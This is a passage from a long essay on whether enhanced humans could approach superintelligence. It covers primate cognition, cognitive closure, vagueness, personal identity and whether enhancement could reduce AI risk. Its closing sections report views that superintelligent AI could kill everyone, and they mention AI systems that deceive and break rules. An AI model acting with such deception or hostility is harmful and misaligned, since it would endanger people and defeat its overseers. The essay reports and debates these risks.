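His view fits the anatomy of the human brain, which looks like a scaled-up primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that it has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as we should expect in a primate brain of its size. That is about three times as many as a chimpanzee has. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. These counts don't measure how the neurons connect, so they can't rule out an important change in design. The total also isn't a good guide to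 intelligence. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as ours, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the gap to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people became so capable by learning from earlier generations, adding small improvements and passing them on. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers learned from local Aboriginal people that they could eat a fern called nardoo, but not how to prepare it safely. Their intelligence didn't make up for this missing knowledge, which had taken generations to accumulate, and most of the stranded party died in a place where others lived well.

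Tests on young children partly support Henrich. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well on problems that required learning from others or understanding them. Tomasello and Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote, had gone further in 2003, suggesting that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up with mental skills not very different from those of other great apes.

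Penn and colleagues think the break between human and animal minds is too deep for language or culture to explain. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found their evidence about animals convincing but asked whether the break might come from external symbol systems. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant claimed that a person 20,000 years ago was closer in capability to a chimpanzee than to a modern person with the internet. Another objected that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

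Differences in the brain and accumulated culture probably both help explain the gap between humans and apes. Apes that grow up in human homes do not learn physics, so culture can only accumulate in minds that can absorb it. But if a modest change in the brain allowed culture to produce most of the gap, the comparison with apes is less discouraging for enhanced people. In that case, a superintelligence might be far ahead of us mainly because it had learned more and shared its knowledge better, and we could gradually learn from what it knew.

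### Did a chimpanzee have a better memory than people?

In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could do a memory task that university students could not. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen, and after a fraction of a second white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had covered. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 tries.

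When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the nine students both answered correctly about 80% of the time, according to The Signal (2007). At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, Ayumu still scored about 80%, but the students scored 40%. Matsuzawa speculated in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* that humans had lost this kind of memory in exchange for abilities such as language.

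The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people, who then matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 15,000 trials over about 15 weeks. Practising with the 650-millisecond display also improved their scores at 210 milliseconds. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, report that the trained students scored 90%, higher than Ayumu. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, admits that he repeated the original claim in 2012, after other researchers had shown it was wrong.

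Read and colleagues also doubt that the task tests working memory. A bright display can leave a brief image in the eye, and players might read the numerals from that image. When Cook and Wilson covered the numerals with a pattern, which should disrupt the image, their students' scores fell to about 80%. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold only one to three items in working memory, while people can hold five to nine. Other researchers dispute this. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a search task in which the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items and one remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues object that the team compared these exceptional animals with average children.

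Even if nobody had matched Ayumu, his skill would have made him superior at only one task. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees had difficulty ordering numerals when some had two digits, even when the numerals stayed visible. The students showed that a difference in practice alone can produce a large gap in scores. We should be equally careful in interpreting the results when animals fail a test of reasoning about relations, or when a machine beats people who have never trained for the task.

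### Are some truths closed to the human mind?

The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further than Bostrom by claiming that humans will never understand some truths. He calls this cognitive closure, and defines a mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough for it to understand the theory (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). Dogs, for example, seem to be closed to prime numbers.

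McGinn thinks we understand things by breaking them into basic parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He argues that consciousness can't be understood this way, so we will never see how a brain produces it. He thinks the explanation would involve nothing supernatural, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the astronomer Martin Rees raises a similar worry about physics, that a full understanding of reality might require concepts we are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism.

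Boudry and colleagues reply that McGinn confuses being unable to develop a correct theory (representational closure) with having a correct theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively (imaginative closure). Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and since each extra dimension doubles the number, a tesseract has 16. Mathematicians can also work out its edges, faces and symmetries, but probably can't picture it as they picture a cube. Likewise, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although Richard Feynman said nobody understood it.

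Part of McGinn's evidence is that we feel bewildered when we think about how the brain produces the mind. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, but scientists developed it anyway. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) had already warned that people often conclude too quickly, from the fact that biology limits science, that there are problems we can't solve.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reasoned that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, so humans would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though our biology has hardly changed since then. Writing, mathematics, instruments and cooperation let people do far more than a single unaided brain could. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to make progress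 harder but never impossible. Even intuition improves with practice. An experienced physicist can sense that a result in quantum mechanics must be wrong before doing the calculation.

The history of science is encouraging, but it is a biased sample because it includes only problems that people were able to notice, whether or not they solved them. A monkey reviewing its own record would not count its failure to understand Darwinism. Boudry and colleagues reasonably insist that McGinn should show that no possible tool would help us understand consciousness, but they can't show that every problem has a tool that would help us solve it.

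Their reply also weakens Bostrom's argument less than McGinn's. Suppose people can develop every correct theory, but a superintelligence finds quantum mechanics as intuitive as we find catching a ball. It would notice promising ideas that a physicist could reach only after months of calculation. Imaginative closure alone might therefore prevent people from doing, in practice, some of the work a superintelligence could do.

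### Could a person do it all with pencil and paper?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that nothing is in principle beyond human understanding. Part of his case rests on Alan Turing's discovery that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that such a machine could simulate any physical system, including a brain or a superintelligence. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the machine's rules, so a superintelligence could not compute anything that was beyond a person in principle.

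In practice, speed makes a large difference. Suppose a superintelligence performs 10¹⁵ steps a second and a person performs one. One second of the superintelligence's thought would take the person 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years. All 8 billion people together could do it in about 35 hours, but only if they could divide the work perfectly and nobody had to wait for someone else's result. Deutsch's argument is therefore compatible with quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines by what people can't do in practice.

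If the customer used a computer instead of a pencil, time would no longer be a problem, but she might not understand the result. In some chess endings with only seven pieces, computers have found winning lines more than 500 moves long. A strong player can check that every move is legal and that the line ends in checkmate without knowing what most of the moves are for.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room". He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers seem to come from a native speaker. Searle concluded that following the rules does not produce understanding. Some critics reply that the man, the rulebook and the paper might understand Chinese together as a system. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand it. Similarly, if the customer worked through a superintelligence's program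 by hand, she might be part of a superintelligent system without being superintelligent herself.

If following the steps were enough for understanding, chimpanzees might be able to understand anything too. In 1996, the computer scientist Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with only 22 rules. A chimpanzee that can learn the order of nine numerals could perhaps learn 22 rules about which mark to write and which way to move. With a suitable program and an enormous amount of time, it could simulate a physicist, but nobody would say that it understood physics.

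Deutsch thinks people do more than follow steps. He calls us "universal explainers", who can create new explanations and so come to understand anything that can be explained. We can understand a gas's temperature without following every molecule, and we might not need to follow every step of a superintelligence's reasoning either. However, Turing's result does not guarantee that every important truth has an explanation short enough for a human to hold in mind. Deutsch's wider claim therefore depends on the success of science so far, a record that is biased for the reasons given earlier.

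Universality weakens the comparison with apes. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only certain calculations, while people are like universal computers. A universal computer differs in kind from an adding machine, but a faster universal computer can't compute anything that a slower one couldn't eventually compute. If the human mind crossed a similar threshold, the evidence that Penn and colleagues collected for a break between other animals and humans gives no reason to expect another between humans and a superintelligence. Bostrom's analogy is persuasive only if such breaks can happen more than once.

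### How far apart are Einstein and a dull person?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks we misjudge the scale of intelligence because we mostly compare people with other people. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argues that the "village idiot" and Einstein, whom we treat as the two ends of the scale, are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. A complicated biological structure needs many genes to work together. Parents mix their genes in each child, so such a structure works reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. People therefore share a basic brain design, and Einstein had no mental organ that other people lacked.

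Bostrom similarly thinks that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. organism.earth quotes him as saying that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that we filled this role because we got there first, not because we were especially suited to it.

If Yudkowsky is right, even extreme genetic enhancement might not take the customer's future child very far up the scale of intelligence. Suppose the dull person is 2 SD below average and Einstein was 5 SD above it, a range of 7 SD. The limit of about 33 SD that follows from Hsu's example would put the child 28 SD beyond Einstein, or four times that range. But if the distance from the dull person to Einstein were a thousandth of the whole scale, the child would still have covered only 0.5% of the scale.

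But standard deviations are not units of ability, and the answer also depends on which ability we compare. A dull person and Einstein were both far better than any chimpanzee at holding a conversation, but only Einstein could discover general relativity. In chess, the program Mac Hack could beat ordinary amateurs in 1967, but it took another 30 years for a computer to beat the world champion in a match, so the human range did not look tiny to the people working on computer chess. Yudkowsky's point about shared design is more convincing than his point about distance, and more relevant to enhancement.

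### Which limits would an enhanced person keep?

The customer would keep her basic brain design if she used only training, drugs or ordinary tools. If that design leaves humans without some talents, these methods might help her work around the gap, or occasionally acquire a new skill, as people do when they learn to read. They would also take her further into the swamp that Boudry and colleagues describe. For example, a better memory would let her use longer explanations, and faster learning would give her time to develop intuitions about more subjects.

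Genes can change the design of a brain, since genetic differences are why human and chimpanzee brains differ. But polygenic scores come from data on people who already exist, so a laboratory could not use them to learn how to produce a talent that no human has ever had. A child with the best possible combination of existing variants might be the greatest scientist in history and still lack that talent.

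An implant is the most likely way for the customer to escape this limit. Suppose a device analysed computer programs and made her aware of their flaws as immediately as she recognises a face. She would have a talent no human has had before, but only because part of her thinking no longer used a human design. No existing implant comes close to this, and the designers would first have to know how to build the circuitry that the human brain lacks.

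A machine could far surpass an enhanced human even if she could eventually understand everything it discovered. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom notes that machine components could run ten million times faster than neurons. A mind that thought ten million times faster than a person would do about four months of human thinking every second. It could also share memories between copies of itself, which an enhanced brain could not easily do.

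We could test whether it also differed from her in kind by asking it to explain one of its discoveries. If she could follow the explanation and use the idea to discover something new, the difference would probably be one of degree, however long she took. If she could only check the steps, like the chess player with the 500-move ending, and still couldn't use the idea after years of study with every available enhancement, we would have good reason to think the difference was one of kind.

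## Is there a point at which an enhanced person becomes a superintelligence?

The customer is clearly not a superintelligence when she first visits the Center for Mind Design, but she would clearly be one if she kept buying enhancements until she far outthought everyone at nearly everything. That difference can be real even if no single purchase turned her into a superintelligence.

### Where the definition is vague

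Bostrom's definition requires an intellect that "greatly" exceeds humans in "virtually all" "domains of interest". The first two phrases, as noted earlier, have no exact values. "Domains of interest" is even harder to define, because it depends on whose interests count and how finely we divide the domains. A mind might exceed us in every domain except dealing with people, where it is ordinary. If dealing with people is one domain out of 20, that mind exceeds us in 95% of domains. If we split it into persuading, teaching, comforting, negotiating and spotting lies, the same mind exceeds us in only 19 out of 24, or 79%.

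According to Wilks (2019), Bostrom concedes that his preliminary definition is vague. It covers intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Outperforming the best minds is much harder than outperforming a typical adult, but covering "many" domains is easier than covering "virtually all". The word "current" keeps the standard at the level of today's minds. If the standard rose as everyone bought the same enhancements, nobody would ever exceed it.

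Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* gives a stricter definition, which requires a mind to either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible in every cognitive domain. The second option allows for games like tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. This definition drops the vague word "virtually" but keeps "significant", which is also vague. We could remove all the vagueness by requiring, say, that a superintelligence be ten times as fast as the best human at 95 of 100 listed tasks. That might help someone drafting a law or settling a bet, but the customer wouldn't change in any special way when she went from 94 tasks to 95.

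### The heap argument

The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for a puzzle about such words. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap.

The same reasoning works for the customer. Suppose for simplicity that each purchase makes all her thinking 1% faster. She is not a superintelligence before her first purchase, and a gain of 1% surely can't turn her into one. So she is not a superintelligence after one purchase, or two, or a thousand. But after a thousand purchases her thinking is about 21,000 times as fast as before (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), and she does a year's thinking in 25 minutes. The argument also works in reverse. If she is a superintelligence by then, losing 1% of her speed can't change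 that, so we could undo the purchases one by one and conclude that she was a superintelligence before her first purchase.

The purchases can make a difference together even if no single one is decisive. As the handbook chapter *Vagueness* notes, a big change is just a chain of small ones. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) quotes an everyday example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which a dieter doesn't care how much weight one chocolate will add. A dieter who reasons this way about every chocolate will get heavier, though no single choice seemed to matter. Likewise, a regulator who objected only to the purchase that turned someone into a superintelligence might never object to any.

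Philosophers disagree about which step of the argument fails. On the epistemic theory, "superintelligence" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so one purchase, perhaps the 412th, turns her into a superintelligence. Timothy Williamson, who defends this theory, thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and that we can never know enough about this use to locate it. The theory leaves ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters admit that it is hard to believe. It is especially hard to believe about a word that people have so far applied only to imaginary minds.

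Supervaluationists think there is a range of acceptable boundaries and that nothing makes any one of them correct. If "greatly" could reasonably mean anything from 10 to 1,000 times as fast, the boundary could fall anywhere between the 232nd purchase and the 695th. After 200 purchases she is not a superintelligence on any acceptable boundary, and after 700 she is one on all of them. In between, it is neither true nor false that she is. Every acceptable boundary makes some purchase decisive, so it is true that there is a decisive purchase, but it is not true of any particular purchase that it is the decisive one. Many philosophers find that odd. The range itself also has blurred edges, since nobody could say why 10 times is acceptable and 9.9 is not.

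Other philosophers think truth comes in degrees. If "she is a superintelligence" becomes steadily truer over those 463 purchases, then each step of the heap argument in that range is about 99.8% true. We accept each step because it is almost true, and don't notice that the small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. But it is hard to justify any particular number. We might also be unable to say which of two very uneven minds is closer to superintelligence, just as we can't always say which of two reddish patches is redder.

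None of these theories implies that she stays ordinary. But they are about a word, so we can't learn from them how her abilities change with each purchase.

### Three ways to get there

A word can be vague even when the thing it describes changes abruptly. "Heap" is a vague word, but when a truck tips a tonne of sand onto a driveway, there is clearly a heap within seconds. People can also draw a precise line across a gradual change. Many countries set the voting age at exactly 18, although nobody's judgement improves suddenly on their eighteenth birthday. The heap argument, that no single small step can turn a person into a superintelligence, requires each step to leave the person nearly the same. It would not apply to a single enhancement that took someone from slightly cleverer than her colleagues to far beyond everyone alive.

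In the mutualism model described earlier, small changes could produce such a leap. The model has 16 abilities that help one another grow with a strength of M, which was .05 in the simulation. If they all have the same limit, each levels off at 1/(1 − 15M) times the level it would have reached alone. Suppose each of the customer's purchases raises M by .003 without directly changing any individual ability. The table compares her with a customer who gains the same amount each time and one who makes a single large change. All three start at 1.

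| Purchases | Equal gains | Interacting gains | One large change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4.0 | no limit | 10 |

After three purchases, the customer whose gains interact is still behind the one with equal gains. Her fifth purchase is no bigger than the others but nearly triples her abilities, which nobody would guess from the results of the first three. "No limit" refers to the runaway growth mentioned earlier, which no real brain could sustain.

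Even this leap might look smooth to the people around her, because her abilities would take time to reach the levels in the table. If the five-year Merge bundle made her 21,000 times as fast at a steady rate, she would speed up by only about 0.5% a day, which could be hard to notice.

The results on training and schooling give little reason to expect interacting gains to take off like this. Editing an embryo's genes could produce one large change, but it would occur between parents and child rather than within one life. An implant could follow any of the three paths, and no one has enhanced a healthy person enough to find out which.

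### What would a jump look like?

A poorly chosen test can make smooth progress look like a jump. If a task has 100 steps and a person must get every one right, raising her reliability at each step from 95% to 99% raises her chance of completing the task from 0.6% to 37%. At 99.9% reliability, it is 90%. A test that counted only completed tasks would show a sudden leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden leaps in the abilities of language models came from this kind of scoring. Such a leap doesn't show that anything unusual happened in the person's mind, though it may still matter a great deal, because a bridge design with one serious mistake is useless.

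A better test would give partial credit, cover many kinds of task, and be too hard for her to get full marks. The Center would repeat it after every purchase. A jump would show up as a gain far above the earlier trend on many tasks at once.

The Center could then lower the new device's power to see whether it had taken her past a threshold or was simply a large improvement. If half power gave her about half the gain, the improvement was gradual, and the Center could have sold it in smaller increments. If she gained almost nothing up to 80% power and nearly everything between 80% and 85%, her abilities probably depend on a threshold. Her scores should fall when the power does, unless she has learned something she can use without the device.

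### Would she still be the same person?

People often describe someone who has changed a lot as a different person. Parfit explains in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this can mean either that the person's qualities have changed or that the original person no longer exists. A white billiard ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, a person whose character changes after an accident is still alive. A superintelligence could therefore be extremely unlike the customer and still be her. She presumably wants to know whether she will be there to enjoy her new abilities.

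Schneider thinks an enhanced person might not remain the same person. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, later another to connect to the internet, and then more and more, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Her answer depends on what a person is. The table applies the theories Turner and Schneider discuss to two kinds of purchase.

| Theory | What must continue | Devices added to an intact brain | Chips that gradually replace the brain |
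| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-based materialism | the living brain | she probably survives | she dies at some point |
| Psychological continuity | memories, beliefs and character | she survives if these continue | she survives if these continue |
| Dualism | a soul | she survives if the soul stays | she survives if the soul stays |
| No self | nothing | there was never anyone to survive | there was never anyone to survive |

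In her conversation with Horgan, Schneider used the term "brain drain" for the danger that a customer could end her own life by adding chips to her brain. Each new chip might seem harmless, and the death could go unnoticed because the person who left would remember coming in for the chip.

Many supporters of merging with machines prefer a version of psychological continuity that Schneider calls patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she tests it on Jake Sullivan, a character in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* who has a brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The copy works, but Jake is still in the scanner, and still ill. Patternism implies that both are Jake because they have the same pattern, but that can't be right, since they are now two people.

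A patternist could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner would then be the real Jake, but nobody could survive by uploading. The reviewer of *Artificial You* in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that the modified theory still gives no principled way to distinguish uploading from the minor, gradual enhancements that people presumably would survive. The customer therefore faces a second heap argument, about how much enhancement she could survive.

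### Parfit's spectrum

Parfit's definition of psychological continuity allows for enormous change. An earlier and a later person are directly connected if, for example, the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences, carries out her intentions or still has her beliefs. They are strongly connected if, from one day to the next, they have at least half as many of these connections as there are in an ordinary life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An old woman may remember almost nothing about being six, but she is continuous with the girl because each day of her life is strongly connected to the next.

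On this definition, the speed of the change could decide whether the customer survives. Suppose each day of the Merge program removes 0.2% of her remaining connections to the woman who first bought it. After five years, fewer than 3% are left. But each day she was strongly connected to herself the day before, so she has survived. If the Center had produced exactly the same mind overnight, fewer than 3% of the connections would have held across that night and the chain would have broken. This fits what Schneider told Horgan she would do, which is to stick to slow, biological enhancements and avoid radical shifts in her abilities over a short period.

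It may seem strange for a person's life to depend on the timetable. Parfit would be less troubled, because he thinks we exaggerate the importance of identity. In one of his examples, a surgeon can flip many switches in Parfit's brain, each of which replaces a few of his memories and traits with Napoleon's. One switch makes him slightly more bad-tempered, and after all of them the resulting person has no psychological connection to Parfit, yet it is hard to believe that any single switch could kill him.

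Parfit describes a second series for anyone who concludes that he would survive all the switches because his brain does. In this series, surgeons also replace his cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo. At the far end, nothing of his brain, body or mind is left, and the woman who wakes up is clearly not him. So either a trivial difference somewhere in the series separates life from death, or in some cases the question of whether he has survived has no answer.

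Parfit thinks some cases have no answer. He compares them to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, we can know everything that happened and still not be able to say. If he is right, once the customer knows how much of her memory and character will remain, there is no further fact for her to discover. Most people find this hard to accept about themselves, especially if they imagine that the person who wakes up will be in pain.

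Parfit also describes what would have convinced him that there was a sharp line. If a soul or some other separate entity carried a person's mind, surgeons might replace more and more of a brain without changing the person's psychology, until one more replacement changed it completely. There is no evidence of this, and much evidence that our memories and character depend on the brain. The customer could not settle the matter by trying Merge and reporting back, because the person who woke up would probably believe she was the customer whether or not it was true. So the Center could look for a jump in ability, but it has no comparable test of survival.

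### Could enhancement make her more herself?

Most of the changes in Parfit's examples replace one thing with another, whereas an enhancement could leave the customer's memories and character unchanged. Turner and Schneider suggest that some enhancements could even strengthen a person's identity, if a psychological theory of identity is correct. For example, a device that recovered memories the customer would otherwise have lost would give her more connections to her past. This answers Schneider's worry only if such a theory is correct, and it comes from Schneider and a co-author rather than from an opponent.

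Psychological theories differ on this point. On the narrative view, a person also needs a story that makes sense of her life. Some people already wear cameras that take pictures throughout the day, and software can arrange the pictures into such a story. This might help the wearer understand her life, or it might weaken her identity because she is no longer the one making sense of it. Turner and Schneider leave the question open.

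They advise adding devices to intact brain tissue rather than replacing it, which would be safer if the brain-based theory is true. They warn that even this might not be enough if the enhancement were radical. They also want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as companies must disclose medical risks.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement on broader grounds. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts enhancements that keep people within or close to the range of existing human abilities, but not ones that take them far beyond it. One of his concerns is that what we remember about our lives depends partly on what still interests us, and a vastly more capable mind might find little interesting about its human years. The customer's connections to her past could then fade even though no surgeon had removed anything. He also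 argues that we value many activities from a human point of view, so she could become objectively better at them but lose what had made them worthwhile to her.

The argument about memory is the weaker of the two. Adults have also lost interest in most of what mattered to them at four, but few people think the child died as a result. A memory device like the one Turner and Schneider describe might prevent the loss of memory anyway. Agar's point about value doesn't depend on whether she survives, and it gives her a reason to hesitate, although she can't know in advance what she would come to value instead. His limit, "far beyond" human abilities, is as vague as Bostrom's "greatly", so he can't tell her which purchase to refuse. Like the dieter, though, she would be unwise to accept them all for that reason.

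### Two boundaries, in either order

The customer could become a superintelligence and remain the same person. If devices worked alongside her intact brain, kept her memories and plans, and made her a little faster every day, she could end up thinking thousands of times as fast as anyone else. She would have survived on the psychological view, and probably on the brain-based view too, although as the devices take over more of the thinking, it becomes harder to say that she is the one doing it.

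An enhanced person could also cease to exist while still far from superintelligence. The android in *Mindscan* thinks no better than Jake did, yet Schneider argues that it isn't him. If Parfit's surgeon flipped all the switches, the result would be someone with Napoleon's character and an ordinary man's brain. A badly designed version of Zen Garden might calm the customer by erasing most of what she remembered and cared about, without raising her score on any test.

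If she did cease to exist on the way, the result might still be a superintelligence, but she would not have become one. In *Future Minds* (2008), Schneider concluded that an enhancement of this kind "does not really enhance you". Some people might still want it, such as someone who doesn't believe in a self but values adding a greater mind to the universe. Schneider told Horgan that after hundreds of years of being herself, she might choose such a change even knowing that it could end her existence.

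## Would enhancing people make an AI catastrophe less likely?

An enhanced person who falls far short of superintelligence could still affect what happens when machines approach it. She might work out how to make them safe, persuade governments to stop companies from building them, or build one herself. How much she could do depends partly on how quickly enhanced people could improve on their own enhancements.

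### Could enhancement feed on itself?

Good's machines design better machines, and enhanced scientists could similarly design better enhancements. Chalmers argues that this kind of loop can start only if the method that produces the first intelligent system is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them. Copying a brain into a computer is extendible only up to a point, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

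Chalmers thinks genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible. Embryo selection would be extendible only up to a point, since each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Editing would go further if scientists kept finding new variants to change. Implants look easy to extend because engineers can replace old devices with better ones, but nobody has yet made an implant that improves a healthy person's reasoning.

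Even an extendible method is slow if each cycle has to wait for children to grow up. A child needs two decades or more to become a researcher, while AI companies release better models every few months. In the earlier example, 49 generations that each improved an ability by 10% multiplied it by more than 100. AI would take about 25 years to improve that much with a new generation every six months, while people would take more than 1,200 years with a new generation every 25 years.

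Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory would have much shorter rounds, but it would not speed up this loop. Although the embryos' scores would rise with each round, the scientists would be no cleverer until the final embryos had grown up. Careful scientists would also want to see how the first enhanced children turned out, and *Biointelligence Explosion* notes that randomised trials of genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long.

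Enhancing adults would remove the wait for a child to grow up from each cycle. The customer at the Center for Mind Design could return to work within weeks or months of an operation. If each new device took three years to design, test and learn to use, she could go through eight cycles in 25 years. A laboratory could also offer the first devices to scientists who had already shown good judgement, which is impossible with embryos. These advantages are hypothetical until someone finds an adult method that works.

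Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, and they don't think enhanced people could keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would build the racing car long before the horse. They still support enhancement because more capable people might find a way to avoid the race.

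### Why might abler people make AI safer?

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that sounds right. Alchemists had the same trouble, and felt they were making progress towards turning lead into gold. Scientists can usually correct their mistakes, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to do so.

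The researchers would therefore have to be right the first time. Einstein came close to doing this with general relativity, which he worked out from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting an idea to work when it won't.

AI companies hope to get this help from AI instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would at least start with human brains and emotions, so others could understand their motives.

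The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that very clever people know when they are wrong. Isaac Newton, one of the ablest scientists who ever lived, spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent about 30 years on a unified theory of physics that he never got to work. We can't learn much about more capable minds from two men, but nothing in their records suggests that such mistakes disappear near the top of the human range.

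Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website, suggests that they could design better treaties, professional rules and social norms. They might also advance medicine and technology so fast that people would see less reason to gamble on superhuman AI.

Benson-Tilsen develops this point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), which is about human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk. He argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, AI companies could no longer use those goals to justify the risk. That would weaken one motive for building AI, but companies would still want systems that they can copy cheaply and run all day.

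Benson-Tilsen also expects more capable AI researchers to show more restraint. Someone who understands exponential growth is frightened by the first thousand cases in a pandemic, while others become frightened only when the hospitals are full. Similarly, a more capable researcher might find the danger from AI too vivid to ignore. If many people who were obviously more capable than today's researchers said that AI was too dangerous to build, other researchers would find it harder to keep building it.

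The record so far is discouraging. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies have since built much more powerful systems. They were evidently intelligent enough to see the danger. But each of them may think that if they stopped, someone less careful would take the lead, and greater intelligence would not remove that reason to continue. It might help them negotiate an agreement for everyone to stop, though.

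Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test to answer those who still think enhancement would increase the risk. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and expects most of us to say no. It would then be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one. A critic could answer yes, since people who weren't clever enough to build a superintelligence would never face this danger. Benson-Tilsen himself raises another objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), which is that our laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could do harm.

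### Which research would speed up more?

According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom acknowledges that making people smarter could bring superintelligent machines sooner. But in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he suggests that if superintelligence doesn't arrive until the second half of the century, a group of enhanced people could have time to work on controlling it.

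If enhancement sped up all research, the outcome would depend on which research it sped up most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI is 20 years away, and that 10 of those years depend on difficult ideas and 10 on money, chips and routine work. Suppose also that learning to make it safe would take 30 years, 25 of which depend on ideas.

| Effect of enhanced researchers | Years to dangerous AI | Years to safe AI |
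| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 30 |
| All work twice as fast in both fields | 10 | 15 |
| Ideas five times as fast in both fields | 12 | 10 |
| Ideas five times as fast in AI, twice as fast in safety | 12 | 17.5 |

If safety research and AI development both went twice as fast, dangerous AI would still arrive before the safety research was finished, and it would arrive ten years sooner. Safety research would finish first only if it depends more on new ideas than AI development does, and enhanced people are equally good at producing ideas in both fields.

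Many of the harms that Benson-Tilsen lists are reasons to doubt the second condition. AI developers can run many experiments at once and combine whatever works, while alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they know where to look next. They can study deception and rule-breaking in current AI, but the systems that worry them most don't exist yet, and a method that works on current AI might fail on a much more capable system.

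Benson-Tilsen is also concerned about theoretical AI research, which depends heavily on ideas. People can do it with ordinary computers, so governments would find it much harder to detect than a huge data centre. Large AI projects would also benefit, since they have the money and status to recruit enhanced people.

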